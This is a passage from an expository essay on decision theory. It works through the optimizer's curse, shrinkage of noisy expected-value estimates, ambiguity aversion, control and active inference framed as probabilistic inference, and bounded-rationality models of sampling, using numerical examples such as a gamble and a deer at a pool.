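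Defenders of expected utility use the Dutch book argument against agents of this kind. If the prices at which someone will trade bets don't obey the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Hill answers that the argument assumes the agent would buy and sell each bet at the same price. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black ones and at least 20 white ones. An agent might pay at most $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million if the next ball is black, and might refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000. The bookmaker can't make a certain profit from these prices. The agent might also pay much more than 10 cents for a bet that wins $1, which Hill doesn't consider irrational.

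The last point creates a problem, though. Suppose the agent would pay 40 cents for the $1 bet. A million such bets on the same draw would cost it $400,000, although together they are the bet it would pay at most $100,000 for. To avoid this, the agent has to recognise which of its small decisions add up to a large one. Hill's theory also explains how weight could affect choice only once an agent has translated weight into confidence, and he deliberately leaves aside how to do that. An agent that is very confident after three observations could therefore follow his rule perfectly and act as boldly as any maximiser of expected utility.

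### Why the highest estimate disappoints

Another reason to distrust options with little evidence behind them doesn't require a new theory of choice. A bounded agent has only estimates of expected value, and estimates contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that an agent that takes its estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect its choice to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased.

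In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the agent estimates each value with a random error whose standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the agent expects to gain 0.85 but on average gains nothing. With ten such options, the highest estimate would average about 1.54. This happens because the highest estimate is usually one that random error has raised. The effect is smaller when the true values are further apart, because the error then has less influence on which option ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct the size of the gap between expected and actual gains in some of their simulations, but the pattern remained.

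Their remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and combine it with a prior belief about how good such options usually are. The agent can learn this prior partly from the options themselves, since a group of similar estimates gives information about what is typical. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions another paper that uses it, which came out a year after Smith and Winkler's and overlaps with theirs.

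### Karnofsky's argument and the shrinkage formula

Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, applied the same reasoning to donations in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised the practice of multiplying several rough guesses together and treating the product as the value of a donation. If someone is certain they can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, this practice ranks the research above the rescue.

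Karnofsky also compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, dealt with this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. By that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

A charity has no count of reviews, so GiveWell uses a formula in which the size of the likely error takes its place. It assumes that the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. As in Tajima and colleagues' example of the two lunches, Bayes' rule then gives a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is less uncertain. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate x with an error of standard deviation e has an adjusted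 value of

x ÷ (1 + e²).

The estimate shrinks towards the prior mean, and it shrinks more when the error is larger:

| Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 |

Adjusting estimates for their error can reverse their order. An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 adjusts to about 0.1, while an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 adjusts to about 1.

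The last row illustrates GiveWell's answer to the puzzle of Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless you hand over a few dollars. A large enough number seems to make paying the better choice, however improbable the threat. GiveWell assumes that the error in such a claim is as large as the claim itself. A claim of size X is then worth X ÷ (X² + 1), which is close to 1 ÷ X when X is large, so a bigger threat should get less attention.

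That conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. If the error stayed the same while the claim grew, the adjusted value would grow too. The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post, accepted the need for adjustment but denied that the right prior for the mugger's claim is a bell curve over either the value or its logarithm. A bell curve makes extreme values almost impossible. With a prior that gives them more probability, the adjusted value of an extravagant claim need not shrink to nearly nothing.

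Even for ordinary charities the prior matters a great deal. Another commenter, David Barry, considered a programme with an estimated cost of $100 per life saved and assumed that this estimate was at the edge of the best 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of 10, it needs about $260. Karnofsky agreed that people can rarely justify a prior formally, and he preferred to rely on intuition and on several independent lines of argument. (Some simple rules protect an agent from noisy estimates in a cruder way, by ignoring weights altogether.)

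### Adjustment or departure

Readers of the post soon noticed that it does not argue against maximising expected value. Ord distinguished choosing the option with the highest expected value from calculating that value, and thought Karnofsky had criticised only bad calculations. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, replied that the objection was practical but still very general. In his view, expected value may be the right goal, but writing down probabilities and payoffs is often a poor way to pursue it, because the calculation is too hard.

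Shrinkage, then, is expected value computed correctly. The amount of evidence affects the ranking by changing the estimates, and once the agent has adjusted them, it can ignore the amount of evidence in a single choice. An agent that dislikes ambiguity still counts uncertainty against an option after this adjustment. For example, an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 and an estimate of 101 with an error of 10 both have an adjusted value of 1 under the prior above. An agent that maximises expected value is indifferent between them, but one that dislikes ambiguity may prefer the first because its true value is less uncertain.

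Karnofsky's examples of restaurants and charities support only the adjustment. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further. It suggests that when two cases have the same final probability, a person should hesitate more in the one whose probability rests on shakier reasoning. If the agent's probability already accounts for the weakness of the reasoning, this extra hesitation departs from expected value and needs a separate defence.

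When an agent will choose again, a proper calculation can rank the option with less evidence higher, as it did for the deer with several visits to make to the known pool or the new one. If the known pool had water on only half of all days, both pools would have the same chance of water today, and two visits would be enough to make the new pool the better first choice. The deer could expect to find water 1.16 times by starting at the new pool and switching if it was dry, but once by staying at the known pool. A deer that avoids pools because they are unfamiliar would miss this gain.

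### Paying to avoid information

The main objection to ambiguity aversion is that it can make an agent pay not to learn something. Good's theorem implies that an agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid an observation that only informs it. An agent that ranks bets by their lowest expected payoff can have such a reason, as Ellsberg's urn shows.

Suppose the agent must choose between bet III, which wins on red or yellow, and bet IV, which wins on black or yellow. It thinks any mixture of black and yellow balls is possible. Bet IV is worth $67, because 60 of the 90 balls win. Bet III is worth only $33, because all 60 unknown balls might be black. The agent therefore prefers bet IV.

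Now someone offers to tell the agent whether the ball is yellow before it chooses. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so the choice matters only if it is red or black. In that case the chance of red is at least one third, even if the urn contains no yellow balls, but the chance of black could be zero, so the agent will prefer bet III. It can foresee this, so accepting the offer amounts to exchanging bet IV for bet III, and it would pay up to $33 not to be told. With Ellsberg's own rule and equal weight on the two numbers, it would pay up to $17.

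One reply is that the agent should decide in advance to take bet IV whatever it hears, and keep to that plan, so that the information does no harm. But if it hears that the ball is not yellow, it has to take a bet that it now considers worse, so it is no longer ranking its actions by its current assessment of them.

Another reply accepts the result, on the grounds that an agent that knows it will react badly to some news may be wise to avoid it, as a dieter may be wise not to read a dessert menu. Agents that maximise expected utility also avoid information when observing would increase the danger, as it might for the sniffing deer. In the urn case, however, the only change is in the agent's later preference, and the agent's own rule causes it.

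The calculation above keeps every possible mixture and updates each one by Bayes' rule, but the agent could revise its beliefs differently. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) proposes the maxim that an agent facing new information should keep the conditional beliefs in which it has more confidence and give up only those in which it has less. Following this maxim may leave the agent with fewer probabilities to consider. If it kept only the best estimate of 30 balls of each colour, red and black would be equally probable once it had ruled out yellow, and it could keep bet IV without regret. But this works only if the agent keeps the right probabilities, which the maxim alone does not guarantee.

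Another option is to stop treating the dislike of ambiguity as a preference. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) treats an agent's preferences as indeterminate when its confidence falls short of what the stakes require. If the agent prefers a bet only when every mixture of balls favours that bet, it has no preference between III and IV before it hears the news, and none between red and black afterwards. It then has no reason to pay to avoid the news. But it still has to pick a bet, and if whatever it uses to choose favours IV before the news and III after it, the original problem returns.

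## Can reward be turned into evidence without changing the choice?

If we could translate payoffs into probabilities without changing any choice, the dispute between expected value and evidence would be mostly about words. The best-developed translation is control as inference, which chooses actions by computing how probable each one is, given that things go well. Nuijten and colleagues say Hagai Attias introduced planning as inference in 2003, and Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives a full account of the method.

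### Planning as conditioning

At each step in time, the agent's model contains a variable O, which is 1 if things go well at that step and 0 if they don't. Its probability depends on the reward r:

P(O = 1 | state, action) = exp(r)

The reward is the log-likelihood of things going well. Since a probability can't exceed 1, every reward has to be zero or negative. This restriction is mild because, if rewards have an upper limit, we can subtract that limit from every reward without changing the agent's inferences.

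The agent then assumes that things go well at every step and uses Bayes' rule to infer what it does. Multiplying the probabilities for the separate steps adds up their rewards, so

P(path | things go well) ∝ P(path) × exp(total reward along the path)

where a path is a sequence of states and actions, and ∝ means "is proportional to". From these probabilities the agent works out how probable each action is now, and it chooses accordingly. Planning becomes conditioning, the same operation that turned a rustle into a belief about predators. The practical attraction is that researchers can use any method of approximate inference to plan.

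### When actions have certain effects

Suppose each action leads to one known outcome and the agent has no prior leaning towards any action. All possible paths then have the same prior probability, so the path with the highest reward has the highest posterior probability. If one action has a reward of 0.5 and the other has a reward of 0, the agent chooses the better one with probability e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + 1), or about 0.62.

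These probabilities also maximise expected reward plus entropy, where entropy measures how random the choice is. An agent that always took the better action would score 0.5 on this sum. One that takes it 62 per cent of the time scores 0.97, because the entropy it gains outweighs the reward it loses. Levine shows that the match with this "soft" reward maximisation is exact whenever actions have certain effects.

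Soft maximisation can still rank actions differently from ordinary maximisation. Suppose the left path leads to ten options, one worth 2 and the rest worth 0, and the right path leads to ten options worth 1.2 each. An agent that maximises reward goes left to take the option worth 2. An agent that conditions on success adds up the exponentials of the rewards on each path, which gives 16.4 for the left and 33.2 for the right, so it goes right about two thirds of the time.

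The usual remedy is to multiply every reward by an inverse temperature, β, before taking the exponential. With β at 10, the same agent goes left more than 99 per cent of the time. When effects are certain, a large enough β brings the agent as close to ordinary reward maximisation as we like.

### The lucky gamble

The translation fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a gamble pays 5 with probability 0.01 and otherwise pays nothing, while a safe option pays 0.5. The gamble has an expected value of 0.05, so an agent that ranks by expected value takes the safe option. An agent that conditions on things going well scores the gamble at

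ln(0.99 × e^0 + 0.01 × e^5) = ln(2.474) = 0.91

and the safe option at ln(e^0.5), or 0.5. It prefers the gamble and chooses it 60 per cent of the time. (Subtracting 5 from every payoff, to keep the probabilities below 1, lowers both scores by 5 and changes nothing else.)

The agent prefers the gamble because it assumes that things go well, and infers from this that if it gambles, it will probably win. By Bayes' rule, this assumption raises its probability of winning from 0.01 to 1.484 ÷ 2.474, or about 0.60.

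Levine describes the mistake as assuming that the agent can control chance events as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from their true probabilities. The score of 0.91 fits this description. If the agent could raise the chance of winning from 1 per cent to 60 per cent, the gamble would be worth 3.00. The penalty for this imagined influence is the divergence between the two chances, 2.09, which leaves 0.91.

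The deer makes the same mistake with far worse consequences. After the rustle, drinking scores ln(0.95 × e^1 + 0.05 × e^−100), or 0.95, and fleeing scores 0. The deer drinks because, given that things go well, there is almost certainly no predator. Earlier, the same exponential recipe led the deer to flee when it compared average surprise. That calculation took the logarithm of each outcome's probability before averaging, while conditioning averages first. The two give the same answer only if the outcome is certain.

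In a single choice, an agent that conditions in this way is coherent. It maximises expected utility and can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But its utility is the exponential of the reward, so it values a win at 148, the safe option at 1.65 and a loss at 1. The translation has replaced the agent's preferences with risk-seeking ones.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, make this precise with a family of objectives that differ in a single number, η. An agent is cautious when η is positive and seeks risk when it is negative. For the deer, the value of drinking is −97.0 when η is 1, approaches the expected value of −4.05 as η approaches zero, and is 0.95 when η is −1. They prove that exact conditioning is the limit of this family as η falls to −1, and that one policy is optimal for every η when effects are certain. The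 problem therefore appears only when effects are uncertain.

### Changing the likelihood

One response is to keep conditioning but replace the exponential with a straight line, so that the probability of success rises from 0 for the worst payoff to 1 for the best. This solution is exact for a single choice. The safe option's probability of success is then 0.5 ÷ 5, or 0.1, and the gamble's is 0.01, so the agent ranks the safe option first. For the deer, the probability is 0.990 for fleeing and 0.95 for drinking, the same numbers as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof.

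Converting reward to probability linearly is harder when there are several steps. Rewards add up over time but probabilities multiply, and an exponential conversion turns sums into products. With a linear conversion, the agent would need one success variable for its total payoff and could no longer score each step separately. It would also have to know the best and worst possible totals in advance.

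Another candidate is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−r)). It levels off near 1, so a very large payoff can't dominate the average. The gamble's probability of success is then 0.505 and the safe option's is 0.622, so the safe option correctly ranks higher. But the curve also levels off near 0, so a loss of 100 counts for hardly more than a loss of 5. The deer therefore drinks again, because drinking gets 0.69 and fleeing gets 0.5.

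Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, compared the exponential and the sigmoid in simulations. The agent repeatedly chose among four options, like a gambler with four slot machines. Each option's average payoff drifted over time, and the agent saw only a noisy payoff from the option it chose. Each run had 200 choices, later rewards counted for less by a factor of 0.95 per step, and Piray averaged 1,000 runs. The measure was regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option:

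| What differed between the options | Never explores | Exponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and noise | 59.47 | 163.81 | 39.18 |
| Noise only | 84.53 | 196.91 | 74.04 |
| Drift only | 323.29 | 551.35 | 103.30 |

The exponential agent did much worse than an agent that chose the option with the highest current estimate. This is because, with this discount factor, it scores an option as the estimated payoff plus 20 times the variance of its belief about that payoff. An option with an estimate of 0 and a variance of 1 would outrank one that certainly pays 19. As in the lucky gamble, the agent assumes that things will go well and infers that the options it knows least about must be good.

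Exploring is often sensible in this task, but its value depends on why the agent is uncertain. Piray proves for a simplified version that the value of exploring an option can't fall as drift increases and can't rise as noise increases. Drift gives the agent something new to find out, while noise makes each observation less informative. The separate effect of noise cancels out in the exponential agent's calculation, so that agent, unlike the sigmoid agent, can't tell whether its uncertainty comes from drift or noise.

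The two agents differ in more than their likelihoods. The sigmoid agent's score uses several approximations and multiplies its exploration bonus by one half. The exponential agent's score is exact and has no such multiplier, but a smaller inverse temperature would shrink its bonus. Some of the performance gap may therefore reflect an inverse temperature that was too high for the task, although no setting would let the exponential agent distinguish noise from drift. The sigmoid agent did about as well as the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in the cases where Piray could compute that policy. Success was still measured by expected value, and inference was a good way to approximate it.

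### Keeping luck out of the inference

Levine keeps the exponential and changes the inference. Variational inference approximates a difficult distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Levine's family contains only distributions in which the world behaves as the model predicts, so the agent may adjust its beliefs about what it will do but not about how lucky it will be. The best member of the family maximises

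E[total reward] + entropy of the agent's choices

which is the soft objective from the case without chance. The value of an action is now its reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, as in the Bellman equation. For the gamble this gives 0.05, so the agent prefers the safe option and gambles only 39 per cent of the time. The deer drinks less than 2 per cent of the time.

Levine's variational method works because it holds fixed the beliefs about how the world responds. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) notes that a common variational alternative lets these beliefs change, and they then tilt towards states with high value.

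The repair is hard to reconcile with the claim that planning is just inference. Statisticians normally restrict the family of approximations to save computation, and they prefer a closer approximation when they can compute one. Here a closer approximation would make the agent's choices worse. If the agent considers both actions equally likely beforehand, the log-probability of things going well is 0.72, and Levine's method reaches only 0.30. The agent could close the gap by believing it will be lucky. The restriction is right because agents choose their actions but not their luck, which is an assumption about decisions and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

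### The planning correction

In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, such as working out how probable each action is on its own or finding the most probable sequence of actions. All of these calculations balance fit to the model against the entropy of the agent's beliefs, but they weight the parts of that entropy differently. They find that planning needs its own weights, which give the agent credit for uncertainty about where an action will lead but none for uncertainty about which action it will take.

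Nuijten and Lukashchuk restate the result as a correction to free energy. The correction adds the entropy of each action given the state, and so removes the credit for randomness that caused trouble with the two paths. The left path now scores 2, the value of its best option, and the right path scores 1.2, so the agent goes left at any inverse temperature.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the earlier kinds of inference are adequate only where chance matters little. For example, an agent that fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance can't plan to drink after silence and flee after a rustle. They adapted a standard inference algorithm, belief propagation, to their new weights and tested it on artificial problems and on tasks from the International Planning Competition.

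In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show that minimising the corrected free energy can amount to maximising expected reward. They describe the correction as a remedy for optimism, but the gamble shows that it is not enough on its own. The correction changes only the credit for uncertainty about actions. If the agent can still revise its 1 per cent chance of winning, the gamble's corrected score remains 0.91 against 0.5. The result is expected reward only if beliefs about outcomes also stay at the model's probabilities, as they do in Levine's method.

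### Adding the value of information

In the same 2026 paper, Nuijten and colleagues connect the planning correction to active inference. The epistemic priors described earlier, which amount to extra entropy terms, don't by themselves turn inference into a choice of policy. Nuijten and colleagues show that planning with expected free energy requires both these priors and the planning correction.

They tested the combination in three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes in each. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with hidden holes and can switch on a scanner that makes its sensors almost exact. In RockSample, it can check whether each of three rocks is good or bad, sample a rock for a reward or a penalty, or leave for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden pits and a monster.

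| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Both corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In RockSample, the agents without the information terms always went straight to the exit, because an unchecked rock is not worth sampling on average and checking one brings no immediate reward. The agent with both corrections checked the rocks and collected 98.7 per cent of the good ones.

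An agent that calculated expected reward fully would also check, because checking led to an average reward of 4.01 instead of 1.00. The result therefore doesn't show that information is worth more than its contribution to expected reward. The planners without the information terms missed this benefit because their plans specified an action for each state but didn't allow for what a reading might teach them about the rocks. The deer would have made the same error if it had judged one spell of listening without considering the spells that could follow. The information terms substitute for the full calculation, which a limited agent may be unable to perform. But the method lacks the standard guarantees that belief propagation will converge, and Nuijten and colleagues had to adjust a damping parameter by hand for each environment.

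### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, ask when an agent that minimises expected free energy will also maximise expected reward. They prove that it does so under these conditions:

- The agent knows the rewards and the probability of each result of each action.
- Its preferred probability for each state is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward in that state.
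- The inverse temperature β grows without limit, so that only the states with the highest reward keep any preferred probability.
- The agent either plans a single step ahead or uses a recursive method called sophisticated inference, which works for any finite number of steps.

To see why β has to grow, suppose an agent can observe every state directly. Its expected free energy then consists only of risk, which equals its average surprise under its preferences minus the entropy of its predictions. The agent prefers lower scores, so subtracting entropy favors unpredictable outcomes. The gamble has an entropy of 0.056, so apart from a constant that both options share, its score is −0.05β − 0.056, and the safe option's score is −0.5β. With β at 1, the agent takes the safe option and avoids the mistake that conditioning makes. If β is below about 0.12, the entropy outweighs the difference in reward,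 and the agent prefers the gamble. As β increases, entropy matters less, until it only decides between plans with equal expected reward.

The condition about planning excludes the standard form of active inference for tasks with more than one step. The standard method scores complete sequences of actions, fixed in advance, and adds up the scores of all the sequences that begin with the same action. Suppose our deer can lick dew worth 0.7, or climb a ridge from which it will see which of two pools has water worth 1. Climbing the ridge and then going to a pool chosen in advance has an expected reward of 0.5, whichever pool it is. A deer that compares only fixed sequences therefore stays with the dew, even with a very high β. Sophisticated inference works backwards from the last step, as the Bellman equation does. It takes into account that the deer will go to whichever pool has water, so the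 ridge is worth 1.

Active inference provably maximises reward when its preferences are extreme and its planning has the same structure as dynamic programming. An agent that meets these conditions does not trade information against payoff at a fixed rate, the feature that otherwise distinguishes the theory. It still gathers information that will help it get rewards later.

### Why the units matter

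β appears throughout the proofs because utility and log evidence use different kinds of scale. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so a deer with payoffs of 1, 0 and −100 has the same preferences as one with payoffs of 0.01, 0 and −1. Log evidence can't be rescaled this way, because doubling the rustle's 10 decibans would change it from 10 to 1 evidence for a predator to 100 to 1.

Adding a constant to every payoff in a choice is harmless in both cases, because the constant cancels. But multiplying the payoffs changes what they are worth as evidence. The gamble shows how much this matters:

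| Inverse temperature β | Gamble's value under conditioning, in units of payoff | Chance of gambling under conditioning | Chance of gambling with luck held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 49% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 60% | 39% |
| 10 | 4.54 | Over 99% | 1% |

Under conditioning, the agent ranks the safe option first when β is below about 0.78 and the gamble first when it is higher. The gamble's value approaches its best possible payoff, 5, as β increases, and its expected value, 0.05, as β approaches zero. But when β is near zero, the agent chooses almost at random. When outcomes depend on chance, exact conditioning has no setting that makes the agent both rank every option by expected value and reliably take the best one.

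With luck held fixed, the ranking is the same at every β, and β changes only how often the agent makes mistakes. But the units of payoff still affect behaviour. When β is 1, the deer with payoffs of 1, 0 and −100 drinks 2 per cent of the time, while the deer with payoffs of 0.01, 0 and −1 drinks 49 per cent of the time, although the two have the same preferences.

To convert between payoff and evidence, we have to fix an inverse temperature for a particular unit of payoff. Levine points out that we can absorb this number into the rewards, so writing it separately doesn't make the method more general. But the rewards then contain information that we can't get from preferences between lotteries. We could estimate the number from how consistently an agent chooses, or derive it from how much computation a more reliable choice would take, but we can't determine it from the evidence about predators.

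### Equivalence and resemblance

The two examples separate methods that might otherwise look interchangeable. All the rankings below are for an inverse temperature of 1:

| What the agent ranks by | Gamble or safe option | Drink or flee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Safe | Flee |
| Conditioning, exponential likelihood | Gamble | Drink |
| Conditioning, sigmoid likelihood | Safe | Drink |
| Conditioning, straight-line likelihood | Safe | Flee |
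| Levine's method | Safe | Flee |
| Expected free energy | Safe | Flee |

The straight-line likelihood is equivalent to expected value in any single choice with bounded payoffs. Levine's method is equivalent to maximising expected reward plus entropy, whether or not effects are certain, and the planning correction removes the entropy. At a finite inverse temperature, expected free energy resembles expected value but isn't equivalent to it. The two agree in both rows here, but expected free energy would rank the gamble first if we divided the payoffs by ten. Exact conditioning with an exponential likelihood resembles reward maximisation when effects are certain, but departs from it when they depend on chance.

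Wherever the two rankings agree when outcomes are uncertain, the agent takes its payoffs from outside the evidence and weights them by probabilities that don't depend on what it wants. This is most of what defenders of expected value ask for. Translating reward into evidence can still be useful because it lets an agent plan with the tools of inference, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to replace expected value with evidence.

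## What limited time and computation favour

The inverse temperature, which sets how much a difference in payoff counts as evidence, might come from the agent's own limits, since it can't come from evidence about the world. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, begin with an antelope choosing which way to flee. If it compared every possible route, the predator would probably catch it first. They therefore assume that the agent starts from a default behaviour, which is whatever it would do without thinking, and incurs a penalty for departing from it.

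### A price for departing from the default

Thinking narrows down what the agent might do. Ortega and Braun assume that the effort of narrowing depends only on probabilities, that it adds up over successive stages, and that less probable results take more effort to reach. Only a logarithm has these properties. If the antelope reduces eight equally likely directions to four, then to two, then to one, each halving takes the same effort.

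Let p₀(x) be the default probability of action x, p(x) its probability after thinking, and U(x) its utility. The agent chooses p to maximise

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1 ÷ β) × Σ p(x) ln(p(x) ÷ p₀(x))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence between the new behaviour and the default, and 1 ÷ β is its price. To find the maximum, define

p*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) ÷ Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this for U(x) and put the result into the first formula, the default probabilities cancel and we get

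(1 ÷ β) × [ln Z − D(p ‖ p*)].

The agent can't change Z, and the divergence D is zero only when p equals p*. The best behaviour is therefore p*, in which each action's probability is proportional to its default probability times the exponential of its scaled utility.

With two actions, this becomes

new odds = default odds × exp(β × difference in utility)

which has the form of Bayes' rule. The default takes the place of the prior, and the exponential takes the place of the likelihood ratio. Suppose an agent takes the better of two actions by default only one time in ten, and that this action is better by 1. The default odds are 1 to 9. When β is 1, the new odds are 2.72 to 9, a probability of 0.23. When β is 4, they are 54.6 to 9, or 0.86. The next table shows why neither agent should go further. It sets the utilities at 1 and 0, and the scores are expected utility minus the price of thinking:

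| Chance of taking the better action | Divergence from the default | Score when β is 1 | Score when β is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 0.86 | 1.58 | −0.73 | 0.46 |
| 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.42 |

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes β as an exchange rate between units of information and units of utility. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) derives the same rule for an agent that has a fixed limit on divergence instead of an exchange rate. An agent with a limit of 0.07 would act as if β were 1, and one with a limit of 1.58 would act as if β were 4.

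Utility behaves like evidence in this formula, but the agent is still maximising expected utility, minus a penalty. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) treats Bayes' rule as a special case of the choice rule, in which the "utility" of a hypothesis is the logarithm of its likelihood. When outcomes depend on chance, the utility of an action has to be its expected utility. Ortega and Braun allow a separate β for chance events. If it is zero, the agent leaves its beliefs about those events unchanged, as in Levine's method. A positive value makes the agent overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and a negative value does the same for bad ones, which they use to model the dislike of ambiguity that Ellsberg found. With β set to zero for chance events and 1 for its own actions, a deer that drinks nine times in ten by default would flee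 from our rustle with probability 0.86.

### What the price leaves out

Measured this way, the effort of thinking depends only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* identifies this as a weakness, because the measure ignores the process in between. In Savage's example of a bet on a digit of π, someone who begins with all ten digits equally likely and ends up certain has a divergence of 2.30 whether the bet is on the third digit or the billionth, even though the billionth takes far more computation to find.

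Another difficulty is that an agent solving this maximisation problem would face a harder calculation than an unlimited agent, since it would have to work out the costs as well as the utilities. Ortega and Braun reply that a bounded agent searches at random until its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits, and that the formula is an observer's description of the result. They compare the search to drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest. Each draw raises the expected maximum by less than the one before, so if draws have a cost, there is a best number to make. In their example, with ten possible numbers and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best number is about 35 draws.

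They also interpret β as the number of draws, and support this with a theorem that the two kinds of choice become almost identical. But the theorem's bound is informative only for large numbers of draws, when both methods nearly always find the best option anyway. In the example above, an agent that drew four actions from its default and kept the best would find the better one with probability 0.34. It would need about 19 draws to reach 0.86, the probability the formula gives when β is 4. The formula is a useful summary of how choices improve with effort, but a bounded agent can't use it to decide how to spend its next second.

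### Acting on a few samples

A limited agent can choose an action by sampling. It imagines a few possible states of the world, drawing each with the probability it believes that state to have, and takes the action that does best on average across them. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask in *One and Done?* how many states the agent should imagine before acting.

Suppose that one of two actions is correct, that a correct choice gains 1 and an error loses 1, and that the agent's evidence can favour either action with any probability, all equally likely beforehand. An agent that computed the probability exactly would be right 75 per cent of the time. If drawing a sample takes one unit of time, a sampling agent gets these average results:

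| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Gain per 1,000 units if acting takes 5 units | Gain per 1,000 units if acting takes 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 55.6 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 50.0 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 42.9 | 12.2 |
| 11 | 73.1% | 28.8 | 11.3 |

The first sample gives the agent most of the possible gain in accuracy over guessing. Further samples improve each choice slightly but leave time for fewer choices. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. They speculate that the ratio is near ten in laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds. Letting the agent stop early, as in Wald's sequential test, hardly changes the best average number of samples.

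Thinking before acting can be a waste of time. Suppose a sample and an action each take one second, every choice has two options, and errors carry no penalty. In 100 seconds, an agent can make 100 random guesses and get about 50 right. If it took one sample before each choice, it would make only 50 choices, so it could get at most 50 right.

The theory predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the more likely outcome, and found a correlation of 0.61 between this estimate and the stakes. But anything else that makes people choose that outcome more consistently when more money is at stake would produce the same correlation.

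These results all assume that one error is as bad as another. A deer that draws a single sample at the pool imagines an empty bush with probability 0.95, and then drinks. It takes each action exactly as often as that action would turn out best, so it acts on the chance of being best rather than on expected value. For the same reason, it would never lift its head to watch. With more samples, the average payoffs slowly approach the expected values. Ten samples contain no predator with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, in which case the deer drinks. It would need 90 samples to flee 99 per cent of the time.

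Vul and colleagues acknowledge this problem and illustrate it with Russian roulette, where a player who imagines only one or two outcomes may never think of the bullet. They suggest that an agent could sample dangerous states more often than their probability warrants.

### Making the rare danger come to mind

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, turn this suggestion into a method called utility-weighted sampling. For a choice between two actions, it works like this:

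1. The agent imagines states with a frequency proportional to their probability times the difference in utility between the two actions in that state.
2. It divides each imagined difference by its own size, which corrects for having imagined large differences too often. Every imagined state then counts as one vote for the action that does better in it.
3. It takes the action with more votes.

For the deer at the pool, this gives the same numbers as the bids in Sotala's reply to Alexander, 5 for the predator and 0.95 for the empty bush. After a single sample, the deer imagines the predator and flees with probability 5 ÷ 5.95, or 0.84. After ten samples it flees more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for ordinary sampling. Utility-weighted sampling is therefore one way for a brain to hold a contest between bids and approximately maximise expected utility.

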